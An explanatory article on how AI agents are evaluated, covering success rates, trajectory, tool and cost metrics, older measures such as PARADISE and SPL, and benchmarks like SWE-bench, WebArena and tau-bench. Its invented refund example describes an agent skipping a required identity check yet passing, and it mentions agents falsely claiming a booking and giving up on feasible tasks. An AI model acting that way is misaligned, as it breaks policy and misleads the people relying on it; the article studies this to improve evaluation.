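# Metrics for evaluating AI agents at the task, trajectory, tool and system level

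## What happens in an agent run and what can be measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, receiving their results and choosing again. Agents repair software, operate web browsers, search for information and handle customer requests, and one task may take from a few actions to several thousand. To evaluate an agent, developers and researchers give it tasks under controlled conditions and compute metrics from what happens. The most common metric is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Most agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method for grading them) report it as their main result, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, an introduction to the field published by ICLR Blogposts. Other metrics describe the steps the agent took, the tools it used, how it used them, and the time and money it spent.

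A chatbot answers a question with one piece of text, which contains nearly everything there is to judge. An agent may also take actions before it answers, such as reading private records, sending messages, changing a database or deleting a file. Some of those actions matter whether or not the final answer is right.

### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and generates more text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, turns that text into action by supplying the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop between model and scaffold in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Other kinds of agents use the same basic loop.

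A run begins with an instruction. The scaffold puts it in a prompt, together with standing instructions and the name, purpose and arguments of every available tool. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model then generates either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run a named function or service with particular arguments. If the model generates a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the call and its result (the observation) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop ends when the model generates a final message with no further call.

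External limits can also end a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a step limit, a timeout and a cap on cost. Whatever the agent has produced by then is graded.

Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the prompt grows at each step and the total text sent grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the first prompt has p tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) and each step adds d more. Then n queries send np + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With p = 1,000 and d = 500, five queries send 10,000 tokens and ten queries send 32,500. Providers reduce the cost by caching (reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt), but a run with more steps still tends to cost more.

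Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, enough to exhaust the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query). To avoid this, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the history passes a threshold. The prompt then no longer contains every step, so evaluators need a separate record of what the agent did.

### Runs, logs and graders

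The environment is whatever the tool calls act on, such as a file system, a website or a shop's database. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations. The log records the inputs, the trajectory, the final output and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the model's exact inputs are hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions.

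Terms vary between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls a run a "trial" and uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. "Harness" is more confusing because some engineers use it to mean the scaffold, while others mean the test equipment that starts the runs, records them and collects the grades.

A grader decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a person, a second language model (called an LLM judge), or ordinary code that compares a database with the expected one or runs software tests. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between them. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge can grade open-ended work but may give different verdicts on the same material, so developers have to calibrate it against human graders. Human graders provide the reference standard but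 are slow and expensive. LLM judges can also label behaviour in logs, for example by marking each place where an agent broke a rule.

Graders usually check more than an agent's final message, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Anthropic therefore defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment, which in this example means whether the reservation exists.

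An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. If a developer gives the same model better tools or a longer time limit, the score may change.

### Four families of metrics

What an evaluator can measure depends on what the log contains. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out a convenient minimum. For each task i, the log contains a mark sᵢ (1 for success, 0 for failure), a trajectory of Tᵢ steps, the wall-clock time tᵢ, the numbers of input tokens xᵢ and output tokens yᵢ, and the number of tool calls Kᵢ, with a mark for whether each call executed. The success rate over N tasks is the sum of the sᵢ divided by N, so it uses only the first of these items.

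The remaining items supply three more families of metrics.

| Family | Question it answers | Data it needs | Two example metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-level | Did the run achieve the required result? | The final state or answer, and a grader | Success rate; pass^k, the chance that all of k runs at the same task succeed |
| Trajectory-level | What path did the agent take? | The ordered actions and observations; for some metrics, also the rules in force or a known short solution | Number of steps; loop rate, the share of steps that repeat earlier ones |
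| Tool-level | Was each tool call the right one, with the right arguments, and did it execute? | The name, arguments and result of every call; for some metrics, also a list of correct calls | Tool selection accuracy; share of calls that execute without error |
| System-level | What did the whole system consume or deliver? | Timestamps, token counts, prices and failure records | Latency, the time a user waits; cost per task |

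Task-level metrics are also called outcome metrics. Trajectory-level and tool-level metrics are together called process metrics, because both describe how the agent worked. Some families of metrics require much more work from the evaluator than others. Timestamps and token counts can be read from any log with almost no effort, but tool selection accuracy requires someone to record which tool was correct at each step, and for many tasks more than one tool would work.

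Published taxonomies group metrics differently. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, put latency and cost with task completion and output quality under agent behaviour, which covers the agent as its user sees it. Cost fits a little awkwardly here because, as they acknowledge, users do not observe it directly. Their other three categories are reliability, safety and the capabilities that produce the behaviour, such as tool use and planning. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide metrics into utility, efficiency, interaction quality and procedural integrity. Interaction quality, which has no separate place in the table, covers whether the agent served the user well along the way, for example by answering every question or not asking for the same details twice.

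Xu's categories are closest to the table's, with separate headings for task performance, efficiency and cost, tool-use correctness, and trajectory quality, followed by robustness and safety. The word "system" needs particular caution because Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, the documentation for a set of commercial evaluation tools, uses "system evaluation" to mean assessing the quality of the final outcome, which the table covers under task-level metrics.

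Some metrics belong to two families under any scheme. The number of steps describes the path, but each step also adds time and tokens. Xu puts step count under task performance and the number of tool calls under efficiency, while ICLR Blogposts groups step count with latency and token cost. Retries are similar because each one follows a failed tool call, lengthens the path and raises the cost of the run. A metric may also be defined in a way that combines families. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines trajectory efficiency as the length of the shortest successful trajectory divided by the length of the agent's own, and sets it to zero for every failed run. The average falls both when the agent takes longer paths and when it fails more often, so readers can't tell from the average alone which has happened.

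The labels matter little as long as the reader knows which records were used to calculate a metric, because those records determine which differences between runs the metric can reflect.

### Two runs of one refund task

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's agent to refund order 418, which cost $60. The shop's policy requires an identity check before any refund. The agent can look up a customer, verify an identity, read an order and issue a refund. The grader compares the database at the end of the run with a goal state in which order 418 has a $60 refund and nothing else has changed.

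| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls, in order | `get_customer`; `verify_identity`; `get_order(418)`; `issue_refund(418)`; `get_order(418)` | `get_customer`; `get_order(419)`; `get_order(418)` six times; `issue_refund(481)`, which the shop's system rejects; `issue_refund(418)`; `get_order(418)` |
| Number of tool calls | 5 | 11 |
| Tokens | 8,000 | 56,000 |
| Time | 14 seconds | 90 seconds |
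| Identity check | Yes, before the refund | None |
| Final database | $60 refund on order 418 | $60 refund on order 418 |
| Grader's verdict | Pass | Pass |

In run B, the agent opens the wrong order, reads the right one six times, then swaps two digits and requests a refund on order 481. The system rejects that request, so it changes nothing. The agent then refunds order 418 without ever verifying the customer's identity. The two databases match, and both runs pass.

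In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each user at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and postcode, even if the user has already supplied a user ID. The agent must also obtain an explicit yes before any action that changes the database. The reward is the product of two marks, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information the user needed. Neither mark depends on whether the agent authenticated the user. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, because the agent might issue a return without the user's confirmation.

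They accepted the gap because conversations about the same request can unfold in many ways, and human judgments of them are slow and noisy. They wrote each task so that the policy allows only one final database, which let them replace those judgments with a quick and objective comparison.

### Why a final-state score treats both runs alike

This limitation follows from the grader's inputs, so a better grader of the same type would share it. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines its benchmark's checker as a function C(y, s) of the submitted answer y and the final state s. C equals 1 if the pair belongs to a set of acceptable results and 0 otherwise. The inputs include nothing that happened before the end of the run, so two runs with the same y and s get the same score, however strict the acceptable set is. Averaging over many tasks does not help, because an agent that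 handled every refund as in run B would have the same success rate as one that handled every refund as in run A.

Skipped checks are the clearest example of what an evaluation misses when it looks only at the final state of the environment. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in their model only writing changes that state. An identity check that only looks something up is a read, so the database ends up the same whether or not the agent performs the check.

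A final-state score can also miss actions that the agent later reverses, depending on how much history the environment stores. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order, notices, and cancels the refund. If the cancellation restores the database exactly, the run passes. But if the shop keeps a ledger of every transaction and the grader compares ledgers, the mistake is still part of the final state and the run can fail.

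An agent's actions can also have effects that the grader doesn't inspect, such as an email to a third party or a private detail in a chat message. If the customer in run B had been an impostor, the agent would have discussed and altered a stranger's order, and the database would look the same. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, closes part of this gap by scoring the agent's final communication as well as the database, but *Willful Disobedience* (2026) notes that it does not score required steps such as confirmations.

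A pass/fail mark also hides how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Both receive a zero. This problem is easier to fix because the final states differ, so a more detailed outcome score could distinguish the two failures. No outcome score can distinguish runs A and B, because their final states and answers are the same.

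To separate those two runs, an evaluator has to change the grader's inputs. The evaluator can alter the environment so that `verify_identity` writes an entry to the database, which makes the check part of the final state, or give the grader the trajectory. Anthropic sketches a refund test that takes the second approach. The grader checks that the refund went through, but also requires a call to `verify_identity`, a refund of at most $100 and no more than ten turns. The test also records tokens and latency. The missing identity check would be enough for Run B to fail.

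Evaluators disagree about whether to grade the path at all, and the main argument against it appears in the same guide. Anthropic warns that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. It advises that grading the product is often better. A long path may also be justified. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent auditing an expense claim, where extra calls make sense if a receipt is hard to read or an apparent duplicate needs checking. They also show that two correct runs can differ widely. On one task that the models GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved, 2 of Sol's 3 steps brought in new evidence, compared with 2 of DeepSeek's 15.

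Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that a success obtained through a dangerous step or a lucky shortcut predicts this less well than it seems to. They are answering a blunter version of the objection, that only success matters and evaluators shouldn't prescribe how an agent achieves it. Their argument is persuasive for some departures from the expected path and weaker for others. The six readings of order 418 in run B may be pure waste, or the agent may have been waiting for a record to update, so a metric that penalised them could be punishing a harmless habit. The missing identity check is clearly a fault, because the shop's policy required one on every route to a refund.

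## Measuring success and cost before language-model agents, 1997 to 2020

Runs A and B of the refund task leave the database in the same state, but run A takes five tool calls and run B takes eleven. Researchers working on spoken dialogue systems, automated planners and mobile robots faced similar comparisons long before language models could call tools. Their systems could reach the same result at very different costs, and the system that succeeded more often was sometimes the slower one. Researchers in all three fields tried combining success and cost into a single number.

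### PARADISE and the cost of a conversation

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two spoken dialogue agents that gave out Italian train times. The first asked the user to confirm each detail separately. The second was quicker because it repeated what it had understood in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and relied on the user to object if it was wrong. The first agent succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the higher success rate mattered more than the extra length.

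Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, a framework they published in 1997, proposed to settle such questions by asking users how satisfied they were, then working out how much success and each kind of cost contributed to their answers. The score is

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where κ (kappa) measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost, α and the wᵢ are weights, and N puts all the quantities on a common scale.

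To calculate κ, the evaluator lists the facts that the user and the agent have to exchange. For a train enquiry these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. The evaluator then compares the values exchanged in each conversation with the correct ones. If P(A) is the share that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare, since a guess between morning and evening is right more often than a guess among four cities. Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data loosely based on the Italian agents. The cautious agent got 79.5% of the values right and the quick one 59%. With expected chance agreement, P(E), at 0.079 for both, their κ values were 0.777 and 0.555.

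The costs can be anything the evaluator wants to minimise, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances, or the number of "repair" utterances that clear up a misunderstanding. Seconds and utterances can't be added directly, so N converts each quantity to a Z score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. In the invented data, conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a conversation of 23 utterances scores (23 − 38.6)/18.9 = −0.83.

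The weights come from multiple linear regression, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum of several measurements that best predicts another one, in this case the users' satisfaction ratings. With sixteen invented users, Walker and colleagues found that the number of utterances added nothing significant, largely because it rose and fell with the number of repairs (a correlation of 0.91). They dropped it and obtained

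Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs).

Under this formula, one standard deviation of extra repairs lowers the score about as much as two standard deviations of lost success. The quick agent averages 0.44 and the cautious one −0.44, the reverse of their order on κ. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.07) and the users were imaginary, so the example shows only that the method can reverse a ranking based on success.

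The US defence research agency DARPA funded telephone systems for planning trips through its Communicator programme, which produced results from real users. *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Walker, Passonneau and Boland, 2001) applied PARADISE to 662 conversations from June 2000. Standard measures from the system logs explained 37% of the variance in user satisfaction, and adding labels for the purpose of each utterance explained another five percentage points.

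The next year's evaluation covered 1,242 conversations with eight systems. After each call, users rated their agreement with five statements, such as whether it had been easy to get the information they wanted. *DARPA Communicator* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues) found that the strongest predictor of these ratings was task duration, with a weight of −0.44. Task completion had a weight of 0.32 and speech-recognition errors −0.17. Surprisingly, users gave higher ratings when the system used more words per turn (0.41). The researchers suspected that wordy turns were often the ones in which the system read out an itinerary, which would make turn length partly a proxy for success. When they removed turn length from the model, task completion became the strongest predictor, but the variance explained fell from 27% to 19%.

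The weights therefore depend on what else is in the model, so they don't measure how much users value each factor. The models also leave most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, describe the fit of PARADISE-style predictions as usually rather low. PARADISE's developers had warned against applying a formula to other agents or tasks without further testing. They also noted that κ gives an agent no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of a slow one.

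Designers had a more practical complaint, that they couldn't tell from a score for a whole conversation where it went wrong. PARADISE could score parts of a conversation, such as the exchange that repairs a misheard city, but only by assuming that weights from whole conversations also hold for the parts. *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002) describes a more direct approach, in which raters judged the system's responses turn by turn. PARADISE remained a common baseline for years, but according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, evaluators now use it much less because newer chatbots are too complex for it.

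Satisfaction is also a poor guide to faults that users don't notice or don't mind. The customer in run B got the $60 and may have been glad to skip the identity check. In a regression on customers' ratings, doing that check could easily count only against the agent.

### Plan quality in planning competitions

An automated planner is a program that receives a formal description of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, each with a cost, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers have compared planners since 1998 in the International Planning Competition. The 2008 rules for planners that need to find a good plan, though not necessarily the cheapest, appear in ICAPS's *Evaluation schema* (ICAPS is the field's main conference). Each planner had 30 minutes per problem, and its score for a solved problem was

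C* / C

where C is the cost of its plan and C* is the cost of the optimal plan or, if the organisers could not find one, of the best plan known. A plan that costs 50 when the best known costs 40 earns 0.8. An unsolved problem earns nothing, and the planner with the highest total wins. Speed has no direct effect on the score as long as the planner finishes within the limit.

This avoids the need for user surveys, but it still fixes a trade-off between success and cost. Solving two problems, each at twice the best cost, scores the same as solving one at the best cost.

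The score also depends on the reference plan. Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya (2015) showed this in *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition*, after running the 2011 event. That year C* was the lowest cost that any entrant had found. In their example, one planner solves two problems at costs of 100 and 110, and another solves them at 120 and 100. If the best known cost is 100 for both problems, the first planner wins by 1.91 to 1.83. If the score instead uses the true optimal costs, say 20 and 50, the second planner wins by 0.667 to 0.655 with the same plans. A new entrant that finds a few cheaper plans can reverse the order of two rivals in the same way. Linares López and colleagues observe that a team with two planners might therefore hold one back.

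They also rescored the 2011 competition by the number of problems solved, by speed, and by a measure that combined quality with time. In most tracks the rankings were strongly correlated with the official one. This is reassuring, but the entrants knew the official rule well in advance and may have built their planners to suit it. The exception was the temporal track, where actions take time and can overlap, and plans were scored on total duration instead of cost. DAE YAHSP won that track on the official score, but the runner-up, YAHSP2-MT, came first on all three alternative measures. It solved 145 of the 240 problems, compared with 136 for DAE YAHSP.

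Later organisers ran separate competitions for different goals. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 event, which had one track for provably optimal plans, one for good plans, one for plans below a cost limit and an "agile" track for fast planning. An agile planner scored 1 for a plan found in the first second and 1 − log(t)/log(300) for one found after t seconds, so a plan that took 17 seconds earned about half a point. BFWS-Pref had the highest agile score, but seven planners beat it on plan quality. A single ranking could not have shown that someone who needs a plan within seconds should choose a different planner from someone who can wait half an hour.

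### Success weighted by path length

Researchers who train robots to find their way around buildings, mostly in simulation, had a similar problem. By 2018 they were using so many different tasks and metrics that results were hard to compare. A working group set out common recommendations in Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, and wanted one summary number as the main basis for comparison. They chose success weighted by path length, or SPL:

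SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ·lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

For each of N episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. The agent succeeds only if it signals that it has finished while close enough to the goal, so passing the goal by luck doesn't count.

| Episode | Shortest path | Agent's path | Success | Contribution |
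| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 m | 20 m | Yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 m | 8 m | Yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 m | 12 m | No | 0 |

In this invented case the contributions add up to 2.25, so SPL is 2.25/4 = 0.56. The success rate is 0.75, and the successful episodes have an average path ratio of 0.75. SPL is always the product of these two, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the trajectory efficiency metric in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches half its goals by perfect routes and another that reaches every goal by a route twice as long as necessary. Both have an SPL of 0.5, though most people would prefer the second agent for a task such as delivering their medicine.

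The formula also requires a shortest path, so the evaluator needs a map even if the agent has none. A simulator can usually supply one. For a real apartment, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, first had to build a floor plan from laser scans. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, uses a search algorithm on a simplified model of the player's movement, so its reference paths are approximate. Many office or software tasks have no map at all, and step ratios for language-model agents face the same difficulty.

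*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several more problems with SPL. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the success radius gets zero, the same as an agent that never moves. Small differences in stopping position can therefore swing the score between zero and nearly one, so evaluators need many episodes to get a stable average. Scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable, because a detour of a few metres lowers the score much less on a long route. Batra and colleagues still kept SPL because proposing a replacement was outside their purpose.

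Like a pass/fail mark, SPL gives a damaging failure the same zero as a harmless one. A robot that scrapes along walls can still get a perfect score if it reaches the goal by a short enough path. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommended reporting collisions separately, along with time and energy.

The shortest route may not be the fastest. Yokoyama and colleagues compared a robot that had to stop whenever it turned with one that could turn while moving. Over twelve runs in the apartment, the first robot took 74 seconds on average and the second took 48. The second robot's curved paths were slightly longer, so its SPL was lower, at 89 against 91 on a scale of 100. That gap is too small to mean much with so few runs, but SPL showed no advantage for a robot that took about a third less time, which its owner would care about. Yokoyama and colleagues proposed replacing the two path lengths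 in SPL with the fastest possible time and the robot's actual time. On that measure, the faster robot scored 57 and the slower one 37.

SPL is still widely used, usually alongside other measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric but also lists success rate, path length and "oracle" success, which counts an episode if the agent came close enough to the goal at any point. An agent with high oracle success and low ordinary success can reach its goals but often fails to stop there. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) also records how much closer each agent got to its target, which gives some information about the failures that SPL scores as zero.

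### One combined score or several

A single number makes it easier to pick the winner of a competition or choose between two versions of a system. It is also convenient for statistical work, which is one reason *A method to standardize usability metrics into a single score* gives for combining usability measures. But any score that combines success and cost has to weight one against the other. PARADISE estimates the weighting from users' ratings, whereas the planning score and SPL use a fixed formula in which doubling the cost of a success always halves its value. That may be reasonable for a delivery robot but not for an ambulance. Companies that deploy agents today also have to choose which measures to combine and which to report separately.

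Separate scores can also mislead, because an agent that succeeds only on easy tasks will look efficient if an evaluator averages path length or time over successful runs only. In their simulations, Yokoyama and colleagues avoided this by recalculating efficiency on the 87% of episodes that all six versions of their agents completed. On these episodes, the agents that stopped to turn had a higher SPL, about 95 against 90, but the others did clearly better on time.

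In the refund task, the planning score depends heavily on the choice of reference run. If the cost is the number of tool calls and the best known run is run A, with five calls, run A scores 1 and run B scores 5/11, or 0.45. But the shortest route to the correct database is a single call, `issue_refund(418)`. If that is the reference, run A drops to 0.2 and run B to 0.09, and an agent that refunded the order without checking anything would get a perfect score. To avoid rewarding that agent, the evaluator has to use the shortest run that also follows the shop's policy as the reference, or count skipped checks separately, as Anderson and colleagues advised for collisions.

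## From matching recorded steps to checking the final state, 2021 to 2026

Planning competitions score each plan against the best plan known. Early benchmarks for language-model web agents also needed a reference, usually a recording of a person doing the task, and scored agents on how closely they reproduced the recorded actions. From 2023, researchers increasingly checked the result of the task instead.

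### Matching a recorded demonstration

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Each task comes with a recording of a crowd worker carrying it out, in 7.3 actions on average. An action consists of a page element, such as a button or text box, and an operation, which is clicking, typing or choosing from a menu. At each step, the agent receives the task, the worker's actions so far and a saved copy of the page rather than access to the live site. It then predicts the worker's next action.

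Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the agent picks an acceptable element. Operation F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and recorded operations, so a slightly wrong search term gets some credit. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if every step does. In the original tests, the model with the highest step success got 52% of steps right on websites it had trained on, but only 5% of whole tasks. If errors were independent, it would complete only about 1% of seven-step tasks (0.52 to the power of seven).

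Step success overstates agents' ability in one respect. The agent always receives the worker's history, so its mistakes don't carry over to later steps. In a real run, a wrong click leaves the agent on the wrong page.

Whole-task success, by contrast, is a lower bound on how many tasks an agent can complete, because it requires the agent to reproduce every recorded action. An agent that sets a price filter before choosing a size fails if the worker did the reverse, even though it completed the task. Deng and colleagues acknowledged the problem and gave credit for equivalent elements on the same page. *ScribeAgent* (2024) loosened the matching further by comparing the text and type of elements as well as their ID numbers, which raised its agent's element accuracy and task success by 8% on average.

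These fixes don't help an agent that takes a different route. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) measured how much that matters by testing agents on 90 tasks both offline and on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had finished. The paper also introduced SeeAct, an agent that works from screenshots.

| Agent | Live websites | Offline, no errors allowed | Offline, one error allowed |
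| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on the recordings | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements it describes | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

The strict offline score is lower than the live score for all four agents, by a factor of 2 to 12, so no single correction would fix it. A score that allows one error is still too low for SeeAct, but for FLAN-T5-XL it is almost three times the live success rate, because a single wrong action can make a real task fail.

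FLAN-T5-XL also beats GPT-4 offline but loses to it on live sites. Under strict offline scoring, FLAN-T5-XL completed four tasks and GPT-4 completed one. That gap would be weak evidence alone, but FLAN-T5-XL also had a clear lead on step success. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports a similar reversal, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model trained on Mind2Web ranked in the opposite order on live sites. In both cases, developers who chose the model with the best offline score would have chosen one that did worse live.

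*A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes two looser rules. The first accepts any run that contains the recorded actions in order, even with other actions in between. The second requires only that the agent pass through certain key states. Suppose run A of the refund task is the recording. Run B fails the first rule because it lacks the identity check, and it should fail. But an agent that read order 418 before verifying the customer, and otherwise copied run A, would also fail the first rule, although the shop's policy allows that sequence.

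Offline matching is still used, mainly as a convenient test during development, because it doesn't need a working website. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), for example, reports step success on Mind2Web alongside results from interactive benchmarks.

### Checking the result

A grader that checks the result works regardless of the steps the agent took. It can also show whether the agent did the work, which no process metric can. An agent could look up the right customer, verify the identity and read the right order, then stop without issuing the $60 refund. Every tool call would be correct, but the customer would not get the money back.

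Software was a natural place to start checking final states, because programmers already write tests for their code. Older coding benchmarks, such as HumanEval (2021), mostly used self-contained problems that take a few lines to solve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each accepted change and discarded any where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

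The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. It submits a patch, which the grader applies before running two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and a second set, with a median of 51 tests, checks that existing features still work. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch scores zero if it fixes most of a bug, or if it fixes all of it but breaks one existing feature. The grader does not compare the patch with the developers' own, so an agent can solve the problem in a different way. But the tests can only detect faults in the behaviour they exercise.

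Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to websites in *WebArena*. They built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, which evaluators can reset after each run, and wrote 812 tasks. If a task asks for information, the grader checks whether the agent's answer is identical to a reference answer, checks whether it contains certain text, or asks a language model whether it means the same thing as the reference. The last method lets "2h58min" match "2 hours 58 minutes".

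If a task changes the site, a short program called a locator fetches the relevant content and the grader looks for required text in it. One task asks the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The locator finds the user's latest post, and the grader checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its body contains "a car in NYC". Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should say so. These tasks penalise agents that invent answers, but they also reward agents that give up easily. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

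Final-state checks don't depend on the steps an agent took, so they can compare agents that work in very different ways. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses them to grade both agents that click through pages and agents that send requests directly to the site's API. Step matching could not compare these two kinds of agent because they have no actions in common.

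τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, compares the whole database. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote down the changes that a correct agent would make, and these determine the goal state. In one task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she prefers whichever saves her more, but wants to know both amounts. The agent can read any records it needs. To pass, it must return the bottle, change nothing else, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. This is stricter than a WebArena check in one way, because any unwanted change to the database fails the run, whereas a locator retrieves only the content that its programmer thought to inspect.

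The comparison is fair only if every correct conversation leaves the database in the same state. If the instructions to the simulated customer left out a payment method, the customer might choose a different card in each run. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and re-examined those it rarely or never solved. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds a telecom domain where the customer can also call tools. The agent may then have to talk the customer through a change it cannot make itself, as in a technical-support call.

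Some tasks require only an answer and don't change any state. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that each have one short correct answer but take several steps to work out. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). The grader normalizes the answer's formatting and then requires an exact match. An agent could pass by remembering the answer or guessing it, though a guess is much less likely to succeed than on a multiple-choice test.

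### How these benchmarks stand in late 2026

The original scores are now out of date. Claude 2, the best model in the first SWE-bench tests, resolved 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4 completed 14% of WebArena tasks, compared with 78% for people, and answered 15% of GAIA questions correctly, compared with 92% for people.

By June 2025, the leading entries on GAIA's public leaderboard scored about 88% on the validation questions, according to *Memento* (2025). Memento's own top entry had three attempts at each question. The choice of scaffold still made a large difference. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models with two common scaffolds, and its best result was 64.8%.

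OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove tasks that were impossible to solve as written, and it became the main version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers switch to the newer SWE-bench Pro. The top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI attributed the slow rise partly to faulty tests that rejected correct patches. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer as harder successors with longer tasks.

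OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, followed a similar course. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on its corrected version, and the developers responded with *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The median task in the new version takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, up from about two minutes, and the same model completed 20.6% of the tasks. That result, from June 2026, probably understates what current agents can do, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a later model that set a new record for computer use.

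Researchers have had to replace benchmark tasks much more often than the methods of grading them. WebArena remains in use as WebArena Verified, with reworded tasks and corrected answers, and has a new successor, *WebArena-Pro* (2026). Researchers have also extended the database check. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) specifies which side effects an agent must avoid as well as which changes it must make. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests agents that build a form for the user to fill in instead of asking questions in a chat, but it still requires an exact match with the goal database.

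### The success rate and its margin of error

All these graders mark each task 1 or 0, and the success rate p is the average of the marks over N tasks. The tasks are a sample of those the agent might face, so another sample would give a somewhat different rate. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

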